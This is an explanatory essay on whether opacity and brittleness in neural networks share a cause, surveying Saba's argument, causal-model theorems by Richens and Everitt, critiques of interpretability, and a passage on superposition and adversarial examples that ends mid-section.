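# Opacity and brittleness in neural networks: do the black-box problem and the generalisation problem share a cause?

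## Opacity, brittleness and the claim that they have one cause

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, have two well-known faults. One is opacity, which means that people find it hard to say how a network gets from its input to its output, even when they can see every number inside it. The other is brittleness, which means that a network that does well on data like its training data can do much worse when the inputs change, whether by chance, through a change of setting, or because somebody altered them on purpose.

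Some researchers hold that opacity and brittleness both arise because the network has matched patterns instead of learning a model of how things work. If they are right, a network that nobody can interpret is suspect for that reason alone, and fixing either fault should help with the other. If they are wrong, engineers could make a network perfectly interpretable and find it as brittle as before.

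### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in some numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight (another number), adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a simple fixed function g:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of g turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network consists of many such neurons arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. Each later layer uses the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer, in this case one number for each digit from 0 to 9. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers.

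Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a picture of a 2, compares the output with the label "2", and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller (backpropagation). It then nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error (gradient descent) and repeats the process with more examples. Nobody writes down what a 2 looks like. *Deep Learning*, a critical survey by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), describes the outcome as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. The image classifier that set off the current boom in 2012 had, by his account, 60 million parameters (weights and constants) and 650,000 neurons, and its builders trained it on roughly a million pictures from about a thousand categories. Later networks have billions of parameters.

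### Two things called opacity

A programmer who writes a text editor might call a variable "last_character_typed", but a neuron, as Marcus points out, is identified only by its position, such as node i in layer j. Anyone can look up its value, but the value alone means nothing to them. This difficulty an outsider has in reading the computation is opacity proper. D'Elia (2025), in *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, divides it into semantic opacity, which is not knowing what the internal quantities stand for, and mechanistic opacity, which is not knowing how the parts combine to produce the behaviour. Removing only one of these does not help much, since a reader is about as lost with clear equations over meaningless variables as with well-labelled variables whose interactions are unknown.

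People also call a system opaque when it cannot state its own reasons, but this lack of articulation is a different problem. An engineer can read every circuit of a pocket calculator, even though the calculator cannot explain why three sevens make 21. A chatbot can produce fluent reasons on request while its weights are unreadable. Those reasons may be fluent without being a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the computation that produced the answer.

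### Four kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" covers at least four abilities, and a network can have some without the others.

The easiest form of generalisation is to new samples of the same kind of data, such as more handwritten digits from the same sort of writers, scanned in the same way. Networks are very good at this.

Networks have more trouble when inputs differ systematically from those in training, a situation researchers call distribution shift. Marcus reports that the company Vicarious tested a network that had seemed to master the brick-breaking video game Breakout. The network failed when the researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Changes in the world can also shift the data. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

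Networks can also fail on new combinations of known parts. Someone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" can tell at once that "Eliza pilked the ball to Alec" is also English, without knowing what "pilked" means. According to Marcus, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks for this ability in 2017 and found that the networks coped when the test differed little from the training but failed badly when they had to recombine known parts systematically.

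Adversarial change is the worst kind, because someone is searching for inputs that the model will get wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misjudges it. Marcus's survey includes lightly defaced stop signs that a network mistook for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle that was mistaken for a rifle. Models that read text can be fooled too. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

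All these results concern networks from 2018 or earlier, and later networks do much better on many such tests. The distinctions still matter, because calling a network "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust to.

A 1997 experiment by Marcus shows how a network can pass an easy test of generalisation and fail a harder one. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. The numbers were in binary, with one neuron per digit, so 7 meant switching on the neurons for 4, 2 and 1. The networks copied the training numbers and some other even numbers, but they got every odd number wrong. For example, they gave 14 for 15. Adding neurons or layers did not help.

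In an even number, the neuron for the last digit is always off. The training data therefore fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit", and "copy every digit except the last, and leave the last one off". People take the first rule for granted, but nothing in the data favoured it.

### Saba's argument

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, argued bluntly for a common cause in "No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation", a 2024 post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He asks the reader to imagine giving two agents, AG1 and AG2, the expression 3 * (5 + 2).

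AG1's designers have built in a model of arithmetic, in which adding m to n means adding m ones to n, and multiplying means adding repeatedly. AG1 applies these procedures to the expression and gets 21. AG2 has learned from many worked examples, which it has somehow encoded in its weights. For simplicity, Saba describes its memory as a "fuzzy" hashtable. A program fetches an answer from an ordinary hashtable by its exact key, but in a fuzzy one the key need only resemble the query. So AG2 finds the most similar expression in its training data, bases its answer on that, and also gets 21.

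Saba concludes from this that AG2 does not understand addition and multiplication, so it cannot explain why the answer is 21. Because it can neither understand nor explain, he argues, it cannot reliably evaluate expressions unlike those it was trained on, whereas AG1 can evaluate any expression because its procedures hold for all m and n.

He then generalises, arguing that an agent can explain a process if and only if it understands it, and that an agent that does both can handle an unlimited number of similar situations. That ability requires symbolic variables, such as the m and n that stand for any number, and Saba holds that networks cannot represent or manipulate these. He says they can judge how similar two things are but not whether they are the same thing, and that they break their input into "microfeatures" from which nobody can recover the original parts. Because he attributes these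 limits to the architecture, he concludes that larger networks or different training data will not help. He accepts that networks can serve as pattern-recognising modules, for images for instance, inside a larger system that reasons by other means. But he predicts that they will "never" manage high-level reasoning, and later language models have put that prediction to the test.

AG2's inability to explain its answers does not cause its failure on new expressions. It fails because it has no rule to apply to them, and better language skills would not give it one. On Saba's own account, then, the lack of a model causes both the inability to explain and the failure on new cases, and neither causes the other. This common-cause version of his claim is the strongest and the one worth testing.

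### Three premises that need evidence

Saba assumes "for simplicity" that networks only look up similar cases. He does not show this, though his argument depends heavily on it. Some failures do look like look-up. According to the chapter *Future of AI* in the online textbook Deep Learning with Python, for some months after its release ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weighed the same when asked which was heavier. The trick question with one kilo of each is all over the web, and the model gave the answer to that question.

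Marcus's copying networks fit this picture less well. Suppose, as in his illustration, that the training numbers include 2, 4, 8 and 12 and the test number is 14. A pure look-up table would return 12, the stored number that shares the most digits with 14. The networks returned 14. They had learned a rule of sorts that worked beyond the stored cases, but it was the wrong rule. So a network can be brittle without being a look-up table, and researchers have to examine the insides of trained networks to find out which hold tables, which hold poor rules and which hold good ones.

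The next premise is that anyone who understands something can explain it. One of Marcus's own results is a counterexample. In 1999 he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants pick up abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of examples and extend them to new words. The infants generalised in just the way that Marcus finds missing in networks, but they were too young to explain anything.

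AG1 cannot explain its answers either. A procedure for addition will add any two numbers, but it does not produce sentences about addition. For that, the designers would have to write a second program that reports on the first. Saba's example shows only that AG1's designers can explain AG1, which is readability from outside. His remark about microfeatures also concerns readability, but his complaint that AG2 cannot say why the answer is 21 concerns articulation, and he moves between the two without saying so. The work he cites to link explaining with understanding comes from the philosophy of science and from psychology, so it is about people, in whom the two may well go together for reasons that do not apply to machines.

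The last premise is that explaining implies generalising. A famous counterexample comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and an advocate of systems built on logic. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, discusses MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections using explicit rules, each with a pattern to match and an action to take. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists, and it explained its reasoning so that the doctor could decide whether to accept it. McCarthy nevertheless called such programs "brittle". If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera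 long before then.

A plain reading of MYCIN is that it explained its rules well enough, but the rules covered too little. A defender of Saba could object that MYCIN never understood medicine and so never explained anything. That may be true, but if only success on new cases shows that an explanation was genuine, then "whoever explains can generalise" is true by definition, and nobody can use it to predict which systems will work on new cases.

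### What McCarthy, Marcus and Pearl had claimed

Saba presents his argument as vindicating McCarthy's prediction that people who build AI by empirical methods will not understand how their systems work. McCarthy's own position was milder, since he saw opacity as a loss to science but not as a sign that the system would fail. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, the paper that Saba cites, McCarthy does speak of an "intelligent but incomprehensible result", but he is writing about computerised evolution, and the result he imagines is still intelligent. He describes AI systems of his day in general as brittle and says that most formal approaches work only where a person has decided beforehand what to take into account. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) went further and wrote that neural nets "should work eventually" if they took a more general approach, and that a learning system might reach human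 level without anyone coming to understand intelligence in the process.

Marcus has argued since 1998, by his own account in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), that networks generalise within the distribution of their training data and tend to break down outside it. His 2018 survey of ten faults in deep learning lists opacity separately from poor transfer and from the ease with which people fool these systems. He thinks the need for large amounts of data, vulnerability to fooling and trouble with transfer all stem from the failure to go beyond the training examples. He leaves opacity out of that group and says it "might not matter" if systems are robust and self-contained enough, which implies that he thinks a system could be both robust and opaque.

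The closest precedent for Saba's claim is the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the three obstacles that Pearl sees between machine learning and human-level intelligence: robustness, explainability and the grasp of causal connections. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl argues that causal models can overcome all three. But transparency and adaptability come from different tools among his seven. Writing down causal assumptions provides transparency, while adaptability comes from a method for determining which findings carry over to a new setting. The shared remedy makes a shared cause of opacity and brittleness more plausible but does not prove that there is one.

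### Four rival claims and what would tell them apart

The **common-cause claim** is that one defect in what a network has learned makes it both opaque and brittle. There are at least two candidates for this defect. One is the lack of a structural causal model, a set of variables together with functions that specify how each arises from its causes. The other is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, a 2024 news item in Communications of the ACM, reports research in which even the best language models formed no true model of the world and its rules, and so could fail unexpectedly on similar tasks. This supports the part of the claim about brittleness, but the link to opacity still needs to be shown.

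If opacity and brittleness have a common cause, then among networks that score equally on familiar data, the more readable ones should do better on unfamiliar data. Finding this pattern would at most suggest a common cause, because differences in task difficulty could also produce it. Hard tasks require complicated networks, which are difficult to read, and they also offer more ways to go wrong. A better test is to repair the supposed defect and see whether opacity and brittleness both decrease, even when the engineer was trying to reduce only one of them.

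According to the weaker **inspection claim**, opacity hides failures but does not cause them. A programmer reading a short list of rules may notice that one is absurd, whereas nobody notices an absurd weight in a network. On this view, readable models start out just as brittle as opaque ones and become more robust only when somebody finds a fault and corrects it. Better tools for reading networks would therefore improve robustness only through the repairs that followed. On the common-cause claim, by contrast, a network with the right model inside would be robust whether or not anyone inspected it.

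Defenders of the **trade-off claim** expect readable models to perform worse. Designers make a model readable by limiting it to a few variables, short rules, or neurons that each respond to one thing, and the most accurate model may lie outside those limits. If the claim is right, the best readable model should score below the best opaque one on the same task, and the gap should widen as the limits tighten. The result also depends on the test data. A network may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data but may raise it at another hospital. In a comparison that used only familiar data, this would look like a loss of performance caused by readability. Readability could therefore reduce accuracy on familiar data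 even if opacity and brittleness have a common cause that shows up on shifted data, so a study that tests models on only one kind of data cannot decide between the claims.

**Independence** is the view that opacity and brittleness are unrelated. Among models with the same accuracy on the same task, readability should not predict robustness, and changing one should not change the other. Marcus comes close to this view by listing the two faults separately. D'Elia's position is less clear, because he calls a model's ability to track real causal mechanisms both "orthogonal" to its opacity and "intrinsically connected" with it in the same sentence. He probably means that solving one problem does not solve the other, although the transport systems he wants to model need both solutions. He also observes that explainable AI and causal machine learning developed as separate fields with little contact,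 which may be one reason why few experiments measure both properties on the same model.

Single examples can already rule something out. The table has one system for each combination.

| | Robust | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A written procedure for addition, which works for any two numbers | MYCIN, which explained its rules and would have let the cholera patient die |
| **Opaque** | An image network with convolution, when an object moves to another part of the picture | The Breakout network, which failed when the paddle changed height |

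Convolution, in the opaque and robust cell, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A network that uses it therefore treats a circle at the bottom right the same way as one at the top left, even if the training pictures had circles only at the top left. The network is still as hard to interpret as any other of its size, and it is robust to changes in position but not, for example, to stickers on a stop sign. Someone who believes that opacity and brittleness share a cause might add that this one robust trait is also the one people understand, because they designed it. That is a reasonable point, but the rest of the network remains opaque.

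Because there are examples of all four combinations of opaque or readable and brittle or robust, opaque systems are not always brittle and readable ones are not always robust. Opacity and brittleness may still tend to occur together, which could be tested by comparing many models on both familiar and shifted data. They may also share a mechanism, but testing that requires experiments that change what a network has learned and then measure how readable and how robust it has become.

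## Theorems on causal models: what robust generalisation requires

Saba's argument depends on the claim that a system can cope with new cases only if it has a model of how things work. Causality researchers have proved a precise version of part of this claim. Under certain assumptions, an agent that adapts well to a wide range of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment. This result links brittleness to the lack of a causal model, but it gives much weaker support for linking opacity to that lack.

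### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

In the standard definition, which De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, a structural causal model has four parts: the variables it explains, some background variables that it takes as given, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each explained variable. The functions have the form

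Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ among the explained variables (its "parents"), and Uᵢ for everything else that affects it. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Researchers usually require that the arrows never form a loop.

Take an invented collection of pictures. Each shows one of two shapes, A or B, with equal probability. A careless clerk labels the pictures, and the label matches the shape 75% of the time. A printer then colours each picture by its label, green for A and red for B, but gets 10% of them wrong. The three functions are:

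- shape = A or B, by the toss of a fair coin
- label = the shape, reversed with probability 25%
- colour = the colour for that label, reversed with probability 10%

The diagram is shape → label → colour, and the background variables are the coin toss and the two kinds of mistake.

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. **Association** concerns what people can infer from what they see. For example, if a picture is green, its label is A with probability 90%. Ordinary statistics and most machine learning can answer questions like this.

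**Intervention** concerns what happens when somebody acts. If a vandal picks a picture at random and paints it green, the probability that its label is A is only 50%, because paint does not change what the clerk wrote. Pearl writes this action as do(colour = green). To compute its effect, one deletes the arrows leading into colour and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In D'Elia's example, a network might learn that trains leave a freight terminal late when truck traffic is heavy. But if slow cranes are causing the delays, turning trucks away will not get the trains out on time.

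**Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a picture is labelled A and is green, which shows that the printer made no mistake. If the clerk had labelled it B, it would certainly have been red, whereas a random picture that somebody labels B has only a 90% chance of being red. The difference comes from what the observed picture reveals about the background variables, so answering counterfactual questions requires detailed knowledge of the functions as well as the arrows.

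### A readable rule that fails

Suppose a network has to predict the clerk's label from the finished picture, using the shape, the colour or both. After the network is trained, the firm buys a new printer that uses red for A and green for B, with the same error rate as the old one. The old colour code now matches the label only 10% of the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy with the old printer | Accuracy with the new printer |
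|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |
| Go against colour | 10% | 90% |

With the old printer, no rule, however complicated, can beat "go by colour". Shape and colour point to different labels in 30% of the pictures, made up of 22.5% where colour is right (0.25 × 0.9) and 7.5% where shape is right (0.75 × 0.1), so ignoring shape minimises mistakes. Training that rewards only accuracy on these pictures will therefore favour the shortcut.

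"Go by colour" is about as readable as a rule can be, but like MYCIN it is brittle, since its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. A person who reads the rule can at least guess that it will fail with a new printer, which is the advantage that the inspection claim predicts.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Deep learning systems have adapted to many tasks without anyone building causal reasoning into them. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether such systems must have learned a causal model anyway or could adapt by other means. They answered with a theorem about a simple kind of agent.

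The agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment follows a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of arrows like the one above, except that each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents instead of a function. We can use such a network to answer questions about association and intervention.

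In the theorem, a shift is a "local intervention", which replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), where f may depend on that variable but on no other. Examples include fixing a variable at one value, moving an object a set distance across a picture, and the new printer's swap of red and green. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. They restrict the theorem to local interventions because making the change to one variable depend on another variable might contradict the direction of the arrows, which an observer does not yet know.

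The agent learns which shift has happened but gets no further training. Its regret is the difference between the best expected payoff anyone could get under that shift and the payoff the agent can expect. A regret bound δ means that for every shift σ,

E[U under the agent's policy for σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ

In the picture example, suppose a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. "Go by colour" has no regret with the old printer. Its regret is 0.8 with the new one, because an agent that knew about the change would go against colour and get 90% right. "Go by shape" avoids the shortcut but has a regret of 0.15 with either printer. It also fails under other local interventions. For example, it would get only 25% right if somebody reversed every label before the pictures reached the printer.

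Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who is given the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions can work out the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal connections may be missing. They also prove a converse, that anyone who has the causal model can compute the best decision for every shift, and that an approximate model gives nearly optimal decisions. For agents of this kind, adapting well is therefore equivalent to having the causal information.

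The colour example shows why the direction of the arrows matters. Suppose, ignoring shape, that the agent knows only that colour and label agree in 90% of the training pictures. The label might determine the colour, or the colour might determine the label. The agent then learns that somebody has swapped the colours. If labels determine colours, it should now predict the opposite of the label it used to associate with each colour. If colours determine labels, the clerk will label the pictures by their new colours, so the agent should use colour as before. An agent that responds correctly has in effect identified the arrow's direction.

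More pictures from the old printer would not have shown which diagram was right, since both predict the same pictures. Richens and Everitt point out that when two causal diagrams fit the data equally well but call for different responses, no learning method can guarantee the right response without further assumptions or data from changed conditions.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and Everitt prove the theorem by describing how to recover the model. An invented example, simpler than theirs, shows the method. A walker must choose boots or shoes before seeing the weather or the path. The payoff is 1 for boots on a wet path or shoes on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. An observer knows the payoffs and that the relevant variables are rain and the wetness of the path, but not how the two are connected. In fact, it rains on 20% of days, and the path is wet on 80% of rainy days and 30%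 of dry ones. The walker always makes the best choice for whatever conditions the observer announces.

The observer first announces that somebody will make it rain with probability q, and will otherwise dry the path by force. When q is 1 the walker takes boots, and when q is 0 he takes shoes, so at some value in between he switches. At the switch, boots and shoes have the same expected payoff. If p is the probability that rain makes the path wet, the advantage of boots over shoes is 2p − 1 when somebody makes it rain and −1 when somebody dries the path. So at the switch,

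q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 0

The observer tries different values of q and finds that the walker switches at q = 0.625. Putting this into the equation gives the correct value, p = 0.8.

Next the observer announces that somebody will prevent rain with probability q, and will otherwise wet the path with a hose. The switch comes at about 0.714, and the same calculation gives a 30% chance of a wet path without rain. The chance with rain was 80%, so rain affects wetness and the diagram has an arrow from rain to the path. There can be no arrow back, because the diagram has no loops.

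Finally, the observer leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise wets the path. A switch in footwear at q ≈ 0.833 implies that the path is wet on 40% of ordinary days. If r is the frequency of rain, then 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.4, so r = 0.2. The observer has now worked out the complete causal model from footwear choices alone.

The general proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way, recovering its direct causes, then their causes, and so on up the diagram. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered approximate models from agents whose choices were imperfect.

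The proof uses only the agent's choices, so the result applies to any architecture and any training method. It supports Saba's view that a system without a model of how things work will fail on some new cases. MYCIN, which had rules connecting bacteria with drugs but no model of how cholera kills, fits this pattern. But the theorem doesn't support Saba's claim that the architecture of neural networks is to blame. If a network were robust to all these shifts, its choices would contain the causal model whether or not it had symbolic variables.

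### Which agents the theorems cover

Few real systems meet the theorem's conditions. The agent has to do well under every mixture of local changes to every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. A convolutional image network copes when an object moves, but that is a single local intervention, and someone who knew only that about the network could recover very little of a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less of the causal structure. So the limited robustness that engineers usually want, such as from one hospital to another, may require far less than a full causal model.

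The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. A walker who got the same payoff for boots in all weathers could ignore the weather and never make a mistake. Even when the best decision depends on the environment, there are rare exceptions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. For example, a variable might change the spread of the payoffs but not their average. An agent that maximises its average payoff has no reason to respond to such a variable, so an observer cannot detect it from the agent's choices.

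Richens and Everitt exclude some common changes from their theorem: changes to the task, new variables, and selection bias, as when a hospital starts sending only its hardest cases to the system. An agent could handle every local intervention perfectly and still have trouble with any of these.

Critics have objected that the agent receives a description of each shift as an input, while real agents have to notice changes through their senses. The walker indoors could not adapt to rain if nobody told him about it. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection and argue that adapting to an unannounced change is harder than adapting to an announced one, so it requires at least as much knowledge. Their reasoning is sound, but it does not make the theorem apply to more agents, because a system that learns about changes only through a camera will often lack the information to respond well, however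 good its causal model is.

Later work has removed another restriction, Richens and Everitt's assumption that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. The assumption suits a network that classifies pictures, since its answer does not alter the picture, but it rules out most robots and game-playing programs. The walker would break it if he could also sweep the path dry. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned the causal model in this setting too. One of their examples is a factory robot that uses tools, moves around and transforms products. They give a procedure for extracting the causal knowledge and show how to apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation. They also identify conditions under which an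 observer can recover the full model from one robust agent and use it to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment. However, their procedure starts from optimal policies, which real systems seldom have.

*General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. It shows that if an agent can achieve many different multi-step goals, an observer can use the agent's policy to recover a model that predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.

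### Why a robust agent can still be opaque

The common-cause claim requires a network with the right causal model to be readable as well as robust. The theorems do not establish this, because they concern what an observer can work out from an agent's behaviour and leave open how the agent produces it. Richens and Everitt describe the result in terms of information, in that anyone can use the agent's policy to answer every question about association or intervention that the causal model could answer.

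A printed list could replace the walker, giving "boots" or "shoes" for every announcement, with q in steps of a tenth of a percent. Apart from rounding, the list would do as well as the walker, and the observer could recover the same model of rain and wetness from it. The list would contain thousands of lines about footwear, but no statement that rain makes paths wet. In the theorem's sense, it contains a causal model, even though it is the kind of look-up table that Saba considers the opposite of understanding.

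For this reason critics find the phrase "world model" in the paper's title misleading. It suggests a component inside the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults when it decides. The same issue arises with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. An observer can reconstruct the function from the choices, but this isn't evidence that the gambler has it stored in his head.

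Richens and Everitt are more hopeful about readability. They argue that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a controller that is capable and robust enough. This is their response to the worry that black-box systems let people control things they do not understand. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to work they cite, has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry.

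This method has two limitations. First, the walker's observer already had the variables "rain" and "wetness" and the payoffs, so the method supplied only the arrows and the numbers, and the observer had to be able to announce interventions on those variables. An image network takes in pixels and has no input through which anyone could announce that the printer has changed. Second, even where the method works, it yields a model of the environment implied by the agent's choices. An engineer who wanted to know how the network gets from input to output would still have to examine its internals. Other researchers have similarly used behaviour to reconstruct the street map implied by a network trained on taxi routes, but this doesn't show how the network stores information about the streets.

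Networks trained explicitly to model an environment are not readable by default either. These "world models" compress what they observe into a list of internal numbers and use them to predict the effects of actions. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes these numbers as often entangled and only weakly aligned with the underlying causes, which limits how well the networks cope with unfamiliar conditions. The paper adds a module that makes the internal variables follow a causal diagram without loops, and it reports better generalisation and more consistent answers to counterfactual questions than world models without it.

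That experiment is close to the test the common-cause claim needs, because it tries to repair the supposed defect and then measures generalisation. Generalisation improved, as the claim predicts for brittleness. The experiment does not show a similar improvement in opacity, because a person cannot learn from a causal diagram over internal variables what those variables stand for.

### How much of a diagram's meaning is in the labels?

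John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has argued that people overrate the readability of causal diagrams for this reason. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he starts from a well-known diagram of Pearl's that almost anyone can follow. In it, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

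Wentworth then replaces the five labels with random strings. The mathematics is unchanged, and a program that used the diagram would behave as before, but the diagram is much harder to understand. It could just as well describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. He concludes that the labels provided most of the explanation but were never part of the model's machinery.

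For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities with things in the world, as when someone discovers that a certain neuron responds reliably to trees. A programmer can label a variable in a causal model "tree", but checking that the variable really tracks trees is no easier than checking a neuron. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks, because unlabelled neurons do not give people the illusion that they understand them.

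He is right that causal structure does not supply its own meaning, which is a reason not to assume that a system with a causal model is readable. But even in the diagram with random labels, a reader can see from the arrows that the first variable affects the last only through the fourth, and could predict that fixing the fourth would cut the connection. In D'Elia's terms, removing the labels brings back semantic opacity but leaves mechanistic opacity low, whereas a typical trained network has both kinds of opacity.

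A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that size also affects interpretability. If a causal model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is fair to call the network less interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the comparison may still be true but hardly matters, since nobody can read either model. The commenter thinks that causal or logical models capable of general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled parts learned from data, and would be as messy as neural networks. If so, much of the readability of today's causal models comes from their small size and from people having chosen the variables.

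One could reply to Wentworth that labels are meaningful when they come from measurement. If a variable called "rain" records the readings of a rain gauge, the gauge connects it to rain. This reply works for variables that people measure and feed into a model. But the variables a network forms during training don't come from an instrument like this, so somebody has to discover what they mean.

### Causal transparency and causal reliability

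A model whose variables are labelled and connected by causal arrows can still be wrong. De Felice and colleagues distinguish causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is causally transparent to a person who can understand the causal structure of its decision process, that is, which of its internal variables affect which others. It is causally reliable if that structure matches the causal mechanisms of what it models.

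They illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a coloured digit is odd or even. The model uses two named concepts, number and colour, with an arrow from each to the answer. Anyone can see how it decides, so it is causally transparent. But a digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is odd, so the model is not causally reliable. If colour happened to correlate with oddness in the training data, the model would do well on that data and badly elsewhere.

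A reader can also draw false conclusions about the world from a faithful explanation of such a model. De Felice and colleagues imagine a model that predicts lung cancer from two concepts, "smoking" and "cough", with an arrow from each to the diagnosis. The arrows correctly describe the model's computation, but a reader who took them to show what causes lung cancer might conclude that suppressing a cough would reduce the risk.

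De Felice and colleagues tried to get both properties at once. They started from concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a set of named concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts. Usually every concept feeds directly into the answer, but in their models the concepts form a causal diagram, and the network computes each one from its parents. On familiar data, these models did about as well as an opaque network.

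The test of brittleness used coloured digits. All the odd digits were green in training, but all the even digits were green in the test. Every model failed, including the new one. They all use an ordinary neural network to translate pixels into concepts, and that network had learned the connection between colour and oddness, which a correct diagram of the concepts could not make up for.

When the experimenters replaced the predicted number with the true one, the new model got about 90% of the odd-or-even answers right, a larger improvement than any of the others. The older designs still had a connection from colour to the answer, so the misleading colour kept affecting the result. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the 90% suggests, because the true number already determines whether the answer is odd or even. But it does show that the shortcut was gone from the part of the new model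 that reasons about concepts.

The correction came from outside the training data. An algorithm that searched the data for causal structure had found a connection between colour and oddness, because the two were connected in those data. De Felice and colleagues then had a language model check the doubtful connections using retrieved documents, and it removed this one. This is close to what the inspection claim describes. The bad connection ran between two named concepts, so a check against outside knowledge could find and delete it, but the same shortcut remained in the unlabelled network below.

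## Experiments on feature overlap and adversarial examples

The colour shortcut in De Felice and colleagues' digit model survived in the unlabelled part of the network. Almost all of an ordinary network is unlabelled, so anyone looking for a shared cause of opacity and brittleness has to look there. The most specific candidate is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Researchers have worked out how superposition could make a network easy to fool, and in small networks they can vary it and measure the effect on robustness.

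### Adversarial training makes networks more readable

The usual way to protect a network from adversarial examples is **adversarial training**. At each training step, a program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. This makes networks harder to fool. In 2019, Logan Engstrom, Dimitris Tsipras and their colleagues reported that it also makes them easier to interpret, with neurons that correspond to things people recognise. Part of superposition's appeal is that it would explain this unintended side effect.

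Adversarially trained networks also have more readable gradients. A gradient here has one number per pixel, which measures how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. When drawn as a picture, the gradient of an ordinary network looks mostly like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network lines up much better with what a person sees in the photograph.

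This lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, although extra unlabelled training data can recover some of the loss. Conversely, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that some methods that make networks easier to interpret, such as penalising large gradients, also defend them against attacks.

This is fairly close to a direct test of the common-cause claim, because engineers tried to fix one fault and the other improved too. But it doesn't show what the cause is. A readable gradient also gives only limited access to the network, since it shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them.

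### How overlapping features interfere

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They start from a common assumption about how networks store information. A layer with n neurons produces n numbers, which together mark a point in n-dimensional space. On this assumption, the layer's activity h is a sum of features:

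h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

Each f is a direction of length 1 that stands for a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel". Each a is the strength of that feature in the current picture, and b is a constant. A later layer measures the amount of fur by how far h extends in the fur direction.

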